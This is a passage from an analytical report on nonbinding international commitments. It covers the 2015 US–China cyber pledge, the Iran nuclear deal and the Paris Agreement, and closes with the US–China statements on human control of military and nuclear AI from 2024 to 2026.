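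Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits for the treaty's last three years, even without inspectors. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites American findings that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale. The American report on 2024 added that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The United States could reach that judgement with satellites and other intelligence, but it could not be sure, because one missile's nose cone can hide several warheads.

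That uncertainty matters more now that both sides are free to add warheads. FAS estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, although neither is likely to do so.

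Limited money and staff, and a change in strategy, may restrain the United States more than Lavrov's pledge does. American plans to replace ageing missiles and submarines are already late. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance, which officials previewed in August 2026, would put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. That would weaken the case for a larger long-range arsenal, according to the article. Russia could still mistake such restraint for a tacit bargain, the sort of misunderstanding Lipson described.

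## The cyber, Iran and Paris deals of 2015

In 2015 the Obama administration completed three major international deals without asking the Senate to approve any of them. The United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for their companies, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and nearly every country agreed to set targets for its greenhouse gas emissions. The cyber and Iran deals were nonbinding, while the Paris Agreement on climate was binding in international law, although its emissions targets were not. Outsiders could check Iran's nuclear sites far more closely than they could check the activities of China's hackers. Yet the United States abandoned the Iran deal within three years, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

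### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the cyber understanding in Washington on September 25, 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The White House fact sheet, which Conventus Law (2015) quotes, extended the promise to "trade secrets or other confidential business information" but limited it to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

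Obama called this a "common understanding" at the leaders' press conference, according to the transcript published by the USC US-China Institute. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text. Rennack and Theohary note in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that the governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well each side responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

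The wording left out a great deal of hacking. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office by hackers whom American officials linked to China. The word "knowingly" also let each government blame private hackers acting without its knowledge. That excuse was sometimes plausible in China, where the hacking groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

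### What reduced the hacking

The most detailed public evidence on the results comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company, which sold security services, tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and identified 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Lawfare read from the company's chart that active break-ins fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 from autumn 2015. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a drop of 90 percent in two years.

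FireEye's finding that Chinese hacking had declined is more believable because the company sells protection against hackers and had little to gain from reporting it. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that FireEye cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because each attack took less work to clean up.

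But FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group switched to others that were harder to detect, so part of the decline may reflect better hiding. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of semiconductor and aerospace firms.

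The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The dates help to narrow down the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Date | Early enough to start the decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's campaign against officials who misused state resources | From January 2013 | Yes |
| Security researchers publicly traced hacking to a Chinese military unit | February 2013 | Yes |
| US indictment of five Chinese military officers | May 2014 | Yes |
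| US order allowing sanctions on hackers | April 2015 | No |
| Press reports that sanctions on Chinese companies were coming | August and September 2015 | No |
| Obama and Xi's pledge | September 2015 | No |
| China's new military command for cyber operations | December 2015 | No |

The indictment best fits the timing of the decline, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also links the two. Xi's campaign may have mattered too, because an officer who hacked a company for private profit was misusing state resources. FireEye concluded that the pledge was one point in a longer change. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned against taking the company's figures as proof that the deal was working.

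The pledge may still have helped to keep hacking low. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought Chinese officials might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. They also had a more concrete reason for restraint, because a week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on relations if the theft continued. He could impose sanctions without a vote in Congress, and he held them back after Xi made the pledge. The pledge was therefore part of a bargain that Obama could carry out with powers he already had.

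American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the understanding. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The government said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and several allies also criticized China. China denied the accusations. By then the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on much of China's trade with the United States, so Chinese leaders had less goodwill to lose by hacking.

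The campaign described in the indictment had begun around 2014, which shows how long a government may take to detect a breach of this kind and prove it in public. Even a proven theft may not clearly breach a pledge against theft for commercial advantage. Several groups in FireEye's study looked for navigation technology, which both airlines and armed forces can use. A stolen AI model would also have both commercial and military uses, so such a pledge would give it little protection.

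### How Obama made the Iran deal without a vote

Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on July 14, 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from about 10,000, and enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. In return, the other parties would lift or suspend their nuclear-related sanctions.

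The Iran deal was nonbinding largely because the Senate would not have approved a treaty, as Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress. In a letter to Representative Mike Pompeo, which Lawfare published, the State Department said the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The administration also argued that legal form mattered little. Truth or Fiction's *Iran Nuclear Deal Isn’t Legally Binding, Iran Didn’t Sign Nuclear Deal?* quotes the department's reasoning that success would depend on "extensive verification measures" and the American ability to bring back sanctions.

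Congress had already given the president the power to suspend many of those sanctions. The statutes that imposed the sanctions let him waive them for a limited time if he made certain findings, and he could revoke sanctions that rested only on executive orders. Obama used both powers. The waivers spared him a vote on sanctions relief, but they lasted only 120 or 180 days. A successor could end the deal without a new law, because the most important sanctions would return as soon as he stopped signing waivers.

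In March 2015, before the negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that doing so would be a "blatant violation" of international law. In August, however, President Hassan Rouhani opposed a vote on the deal in Iran's parliament because it would turn a political promise into a legal obligation. The parliament approved the deal in October anyway.

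Russia and Iran wanted the United Nations to endorse the nuclear deal, and the Security Council did so unanimously in Resolution 2231. Some lawyers thought the resolution made parts of the deal binding. Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, describes that debate as unresolved. In testimony to Congress, FDD (2018), a Washington research group that opposed the deal, cited the opposing view that the resolution did not oblige the United States to lift sanctions and that the next president would have "the legal right" to scrap the deal.

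In May 2015 Congress gave itself a say in the Iran deal by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act gave Congress 60 days to study the deal, during which Obama could not waive the sanctions. Congress could then block the waivers by passing a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto the resolution.

The review act required the Iran deal's opponents to find the votes, whereas an Article II treaty would have required its supporters to find 67 senators. Opponents needed 60 senators to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote, and two thirds of both houses to override a veto. In September, only 58 senators voted to proceed, with 42 against, so the resolution never reached Obama. The House rejected a separate resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162.

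Majorities in both houses therefore opposed a deal that went ahead. Lipson had warned that informal deals hide the depth of national support, but these votes gave Iran unusually clear evidence of how weak support for this one was.

### What verification could not protect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran more closely than any arms agreement described so far had allowed. It used cameras, electronic seals and frequent visits, and it watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts as well as the enrichment plants. Before it received most of the sanctions relief, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed thousands of centrifuges and filled a reactor's core with concrete.

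Inspectors found that Iran kept its main promises. Twice in 2016 it slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and it corrected the excess each time. In March 2018 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said Iran was carrying out its commitments. Critics objected that inspectors had too little access to military sites, that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons research, and that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. Most of these objections were that the deal was too weak, not that Iran had breached it.

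Donald Trump had called the deal a disaster during his campaign. His administration nevertheless certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017 and kept renewing the waivers. In October 2017 he declined to certify again, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. On May 8, 2018, he announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and the sanctions returned in two stages by November.

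Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. It then gradually broke them, passing the 300-kilogram limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019 and starting to enrich to 60 percent in April 2021. It also restricted inspections, which left much of the programme unmonitored. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA could no longer verify where all of it was. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September. The United States had tried to do so in 2020, but most of the Security Council refused because the United States had already left the deal.

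In terms of the repeated game described earlier, cheating on the Iran deal was easy to detect, but the deal was unlikely to survive American politics. Better inspections could not solve that problem, because the American president who ended the deal could do so without evidence that Iran had cheated if he had a different view of what the United States should seek.

Doubts about the deal's future also reduced its value while it lasted. Iran expected foreign investment, but banks and companies hesitated because American sanctions might return. The French oil company Total signed a gas contract in 2017 and gave it up the following year. When Joe Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, which the Americans said Biden could not give.

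*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama contributed to this outcome when he chose not to seek the Senate's consent or negotiate a way for Congress to approve the deal. The criticism is partly fair, because more Republican support might have made the deal harder to abandon. But 58 senators were ready to block the deal, so Obama could not have turned it into a treaty merely by submitting it to the Senate. He would have needed better terms from Iran, which might have refused.

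### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

Less than three weeks before the Paris climate conference opened in November 2015, Kerry said that its outcome was "definitively not going to be a treaty". President François Hollande of France answered, "If the agreement is not legally binding, there won't be an agreement". According to Fortune (2015), his reason was that governments could not otherwise verify or control one another's promises. His foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that Kerry was confused.

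The final text satisfied both governments. Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement* that the agreement is a treaty in international law, but that only some of its provisions create legal obligations. Every party must prepare an emissions target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, but it has no legal obligation to meet it. Experts review the reports, but a government that falls short faces only criticism.

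The word "shall" nearly upset this arrangement on the last day. The draft of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting targets to reduce their total emissions, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. This wording would have placed a legal obligation only on the United States and other rich countries. In E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, Kerry said that Obama could not support the agreement unless the word changed.

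The Senate was part of the reason. When it consented to the 1992 UN climate convention, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement with binding emissions targets would also need Senate consent. The Hill's *Negotiator* reports that the Americans wanted the word "should" in the Paris deal so they could avoid sending it to a hostile Republican Congress.

Negotiators from developing countries had accepted the draft partly because of the distinction between "shall" and "should". Raman and Chiew, in *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*, interviewed Gurdial Singh Nijar, who spoke for a group that included China and India. He said European negotiators had asked the group to accept "should" because Congress would not pass "shall". He replied that the United States should raise the problem openly in the meeting. Instead, the conference secretariat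 read out the new word among several "technical corrections", and Fabius brought down the gavel while Nicaragua's delegate was still trying to speak.

The American negotiator, Todd Stern, described "shall" as a typing error. Nijar called the distinction between "shall" and "should" a "super-red line", so the change solved an American constitutional problem but removed something other governments thought they had won. China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, still praised the agreement's "legally binding force" that evening, although the Americans had spent the day reducing it.

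Obama joined the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement in September 2016. Mulligan notes that the Obama administration never publicly specified the legal authority it relied on. Possible sources were the 1992 UN climate convention, existing environmental laws and the president's constitutional powers.

### Leaving, rejoining and leaving again

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement's terms, a country could give notice of withdrawal only three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. The United States therefore remained a party until November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and 21st Century Chronicle dates the return to February 19, 2021. Neither the withdrawal nor the return required a vote in Congress.

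The second exit was faster because the three-year bar had already passed. The United Nations' official notice to other parties, *United States of America* (2025), records that the United States gave notice on January 27, 2025, and that its withdrawal took effect exactly a year later.

The waiting period in the first exit from the Paris Agreement kept the United States a member but did not keep its climate policy in place. On the day he announced the withdrawal, Trump said the United States would stop carrying out the agreement, which he could lawfully do because the country's emissions target was not binding. The delay did allow the next president to rejoin soon after the exit took effect. No other country left when the United States did in 2020.

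American withdrawal nevertheless affects what the agreement can achieve. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) describes a UN report of October 2026 that estimated future warming if every country kept its promises. The estimate was 0.1°C higher than the previous year's because the United States had formally withdrawn.

In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, an Article II treaty that the Senate had approved without opposition. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), relied on his authority as president. The United States gave formal notice on February 27, 2026, and its exit takes effect one year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country had ever announced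 that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so the second exit will make a return harder. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that Democratic members of Congress attended the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026 to argue for rejoining. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, acknowledged that other governments had lost trust in the United States and predicted that the country would not resume a broader role in climate policy until a Democrat became president in 2029.

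### Presidents who left ratified treaties

Presidents have also left Article II treaties without asking the Senate, though critics of executive deals often present treaties, by contrast, as commitments that outlast a president. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty on missile defences. Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on a class of land-based missiles, and from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

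| Commitment | Vote in Congress | US participation | Approximate length | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate, 88 to 2 | 1972–2002 | 30 years | Six months |
| INF Treaty | Senate, 93 to 5 | 1988–2019 | 31 years | Six months |
| Open Skies Treaty | Senate approved in 1993 | 2002–2020 | 19 years | Six months |
| UN climate convention | Senate, no opposition | 1994–2027 (exit pending) | 33 years | One year |
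| Iran deal | Majorities opposed it | 2016–2018 | 2 years | None |
| Paris Agreement, first time | None | 2016–2020 | 4 years | One year, after three years |
| Paris Agreement, second time | None | 2021–2026 | 5 years | One year |

The ratified treaties lasted much longer, which is consistent with Nyarko's statistics, but the cause may again be broad support rather than the Senate vote. The Iran deal and both American memberships of the Paris Agreement depended on one party's support, and each ended under the next president from the other party. The ABM Treaty stayed in force under the three Republican and two Democratic presidents who served between Nixon, who signed it, and George W. Bush, who withdrew from it.

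Courts have not stopped presidents from withdrawing from treaties without Congress's approval. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do so. A federal court also dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House over the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Mulligan points out that Congress had not passed a law against withdrawal in either case, and that a president who defied such a law would have a weaker legal case.

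Ratification alone therefore does little to stop a president determined to leave an agreement, but it may help a later one rejoin. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention still stands, so a future president could rejoin without another Senate vote. Laws that Congress passes to carry out an agreement can be more durable than the agreement, because a president cannot repeal them. If Congress wrote an AI training cap into a statute, the cap would still bind American developers after a president withdrew from the underlying agreement, unless the statute provided otherwise.

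## The US–China statements on AI from 2024 to 2026

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first specific US–China promise about AI, a single sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, the two governments have since announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and in November 2026 American officials described further understandings on guardrails and military decisions. No legislature voted on any of these. Outsiders must piece together each government's promises from fact sheets, press conferences and television interviews, and the American and Chinese accounts do not always match.

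### The Lima sentence, word by word

According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry reported the same point in nearly the same words. The governments issued no joint document, but two matching readouts are better evidence of a shared understanding than one.

The wording makes the commitment weak. "Affirmed" describes a view that the leaders share, whereas "agreed to" would have described an undertaking. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the point would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", according to a White House transcript, but the sentence does not use the verb "agreed". The leaders affirmed only a "need" and did not assign anyone to meet it. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government had to change anything.

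The readout did not define "human control". The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, shows why a definition would matter. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. According to later reconstructions by Western experts, the leaders could switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. A government could call this human control because those officers still had to act. But a machine determined when they received the authority, and they would have had little information except what it gave them.

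The phrase "the decision to use" is also narrow, because it does not clearly cover the systems that warn of an attack or choose targets. A leader with a few minutes to decide would depend on both. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. If an AI system had assessed the satellite data and sent Soviet leaders a confident warning, a human would still have made the final decision, but based on false information that nobody had questioned.

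In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, they pledged to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" would plausibly include early warning, and "executing" would include sending and carrying out the order.

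The sentence came with no way to check compliance, like the detargeting pledges of the 1990s, and specified no consequence for a breach. Retaliating in kind would make little sense. If China automated its launch decisions, the United States would gain nothing by automating its own and would only add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. Each country therefore has a good motive to keep the promise whatever the other does.

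Two other sentences on AI in the readout committed the leaders to even less. In one, they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and in the other they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither sentence gives outsiders a way to tell whether a government has complied with it.

### From Woodside to Lima

Before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, press reports predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the leaders agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise that humans, not AI, would make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

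American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI, but issued no joint statement. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year. Those resolutions dealt mainly with civilian uses and help for developing countries.

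China had seemed to be moving away from a nuclear pledge in September, when it declined to endorse a text on military AI at a summit in Seoul. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of this, described the Seoul text as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left reporters "to fill in the gaps".

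China may have accepted the Lima sentence partly because, unlike the other text, it required no promises about warning systems, which China was expanding. China may also have objected less to the norm than to joining a document that the United States and its allies had shaped. A statement by two presidents, by contrast, treated China as an equal nuclear power. Xi may also have wanted to give Biden a success before dealing with a successor who had threatened 60 percent tariffs. Neither government has published a record of the negotiations that could confirm these explanations.

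### A cheap promise and its defenders

Neither country is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Asked about the danger, Sullivan said he did not believe there was "an imminent risk of that". American policy already required a human to take part in launch decisions. China's Communist Party insists on tight political control of the armed forces and has traditionally stored most warheads separately from their missiles, so letting a machine decide would contradict its practice. Neither side therefore had a temptation to cheat in the repeated game described earlier.

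The promise could become harder to keep. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming ones land. A country with only minutes to respond has more reason to automate parts of the process. Chinese planners who proposed such automation would now have to explain how it fits with Xi's statement.

Sullivan defended the promise modestly, saying that "you need to start somewhere" and calling the statement a foundation for work on nuclear risks and AI safety. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before. This helps anyone who wants other nuclear states to follow, since Russia can no longer point out that China has not joined the Western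 powers.

The statement was a foundation only if the governments have since built on it. Sullivan told reporters that he was not predicting further steps and that China would decide for itself whether to take them.

### The same norm in American law

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed the annual defence law for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The law names three safeguards: the way weapons systems function, the checks that confirm an order came from the command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

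The law is more specific than the Lima sentence because it covers the equipment and messages that carry an order, but it has some of the same weaknesses. It does not mention the systems that warn of an attack. The word "should" states a policy but forbids nothing, and the provision does not withhold money or set a penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter bill that Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, had proposed in April 2023. That bill would have barred the government from spending money on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

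The House approved the defence law by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14. Those majorities are weak evidence of support for the AI provision, because the law authorised about $895 billion of defence spending and few members would have decided their vote on one paragraph. The paragraph caused no public fight, which is more telling. Legislators had little reason to oppose a policy that the Pentagon already followed and that cost companies nothing.

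The Lima meeting probably did not cause Congress to act, since American policy and Markey's bill both came earlier. But the law gives Chinese officials more assurance than a readout could, because the policy stays in place until Congress changes it. It also suggests that Congress most easily writes the substance of an informal promise into law when the executive already does what the promise requires. A cap on training compute would not meet that condition.

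### What Trump kept

When a reporter asked in Lima whether the Biden administration had any assurance that Trump would carry out the understanding on AI, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." Trump does not appear to have renounced the Lima sentence. He did not need to, because it had no end date, procedure or scheduled meeting that would have forced him to decide whether to keep it.

The two governments discussed a second round of the Geneva talks but did not hold one before Biden left office, and the Trump administration did not continue them. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market. Xi named AI at the meeting as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, according to China's account,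 but the leaders announced no commitments on it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but again signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By September, the United States had made no new commitment to China on AI for almost two years.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Days before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry had confirmed that the two sides held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

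Diplomats and security officials led the talks in 2024, but officials who negotiate tariffs and trade took over in 2026. Both leaders listen to these officials, who can settle things quickly. But they also bargain over chip controls, which Roytburg described as one of Xi's main concerns during the visit, so a promise about AI safety could become one item in a trade deal and lapse with it. Treasury officials also do not run the armed forces or the nuclear command system.

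In public, Trump sounded opposed to any agreement. He had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to develop "always under human control", which did not match Trump's description of China's position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) treated Xi's remark as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast with Trump's.

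The White House published its list of outcomes, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late the next evening. According to the main passages, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications by the following day.

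The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The name does not matter for safety, but outsiders can check whether China uses it, while they cannot check most claims about a private meeting. In November, China's official news agency still wrote "artificial intelligence" in its English report on the next summit. Chinese officials may have accepted the new term only for the name of the dialogue, or may have chosen not to contradict the American announcement out of politeness. In either case, an American fact sheet is uncertain evidence of what China thinks it accepted.

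The promise to maintain the channel should be easy to keep, like other promises that only require coordination, but the channel still needs rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If criminals used a Chinese model to shut down an American hospital network, for example, American officials might consider this an AI incident that China should have reported, while Chinese officials might regard it as an ordinary crime by people they had never heard of.

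Some observers compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but nobody has published anything for AI comparable to the agreement that set up that hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union established it in June 1963 with a short memorandum that needed no vote in the Senate. An annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link, and the teleprinters and encoding equipment that each side would supply to the other.

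An AI channel would require both governments to be willing to use it, as well as the necessary equipment. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over an existing line, and China declined the call. Chinese leaders have tended to withhold military contacts when relations are bad, while American officials consider them most necessary then. If this difference extends to the AI channel, it may go unused in a serious incident.

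### Shenzhen: two claims and a Chinese account

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item on a financial news site, called them "minimum" instead of "joint". Joint guardrails would be limits that both countries adopt together, while minimum guardrails might be a low standard that each meets in its own way. Without a written text, it is impossible to tell which was meant, or whether Trump intended a distinction.

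Trump's remark was also hard to reconcile with his other comments there. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described contrasting approaches by the two leaders, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His two views would be consistent if he meant guardrails that governments apply to themselves, such as rules for their armed forces.

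Bessent made a more specific claim on CNBC the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip but described it in several ways during the interview. One test of how much these versions differ is whether each would forbid the guns that US Navy ships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, without a human approving each shot.

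| Speaker | Wording | Would it forbid the automatic gun? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Probably, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement |
| Bessent | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably not |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | No |
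| Xi, in China's account | China and the United States should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Unclear |

The broadest version of the promise would call existing American weapons into question, so the administration is unlikely to have intended it. The narrowest would require governments to give up very little, because none is known to want a machine to start a major operation. It would still go beyond the Lima sentence by covering conventional attacks. But the evidence for this promise is a cabinet member's recollection, whereas Biden's was recorded in two matching written accounts. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

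China's version is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website. The wording separates what the two sides settled from what Xi wanted. "The two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but the passage on AI reports only Xi's statement that the countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The AI passage does not mention military decisions or guardrails.

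Bessent could still be right despite that silence, because Chinese readouts often leave things out. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation that humans should make military decisions, and Chinese officials may have considered the point too obvious to record. Alternatively, Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a military commitment. Two leaders can both endorse "human control" without promising each other the same thing, because the phrase can refer to different things. In Lima it concerned nuclear weapons, while in Xi's speeches it concerns the development of AI as a whole. Roytburg noticed that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before Xi did in Washington.

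American law may not clear this up. The senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee could ask the State Department for the text, but if the leaders only talked, the department could reply that none exists. Senators would then know no more about the commitment than the public does.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on November 28 that neither side had described how the understanding would work. The AI dialogue's next exchange was due by November, and the Korea Times thought this meant the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the presidents' conversation there met the deadline. Xinhua's and AsiaOne's reports on the summit do not mention a separate session of experts or the opening of the incident channel.

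By then, the incident channel could plausibly have been useful. In the same interview, Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese AI models had played a part in cyberattacks and argued that America's best defence was to stay ahead. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. The week's events were a mild test of that claim, since the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit and Xi had still called for cooperation on AI safety. Chinese leaders had complained about these controls since Biden's presidency but had continued to discuss AI safety.

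Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their Shenzhen declaration with Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, in which negotiators could ask Russia to endorse the Lima sentence or agree on what human control means.

### Which declarations each country signed

The United States and China have also had several chances to make nonbinding promises on AI alongside other governments. Their choices are easier to establish than what they said in their private meetings.

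| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Yes, as sponsor | No |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Ministerial statement, Seoul AI summit | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Yes | No |
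| Statement of the Paris AI summit | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Military AI summit text, A Coruña | February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both signed declarations that committed them to little. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate, but they set no limits. The New Delhi Declaration, which more than 80 countries endorsed, is mostly about spreading AI's benefits and relies on voluntary initiatives.

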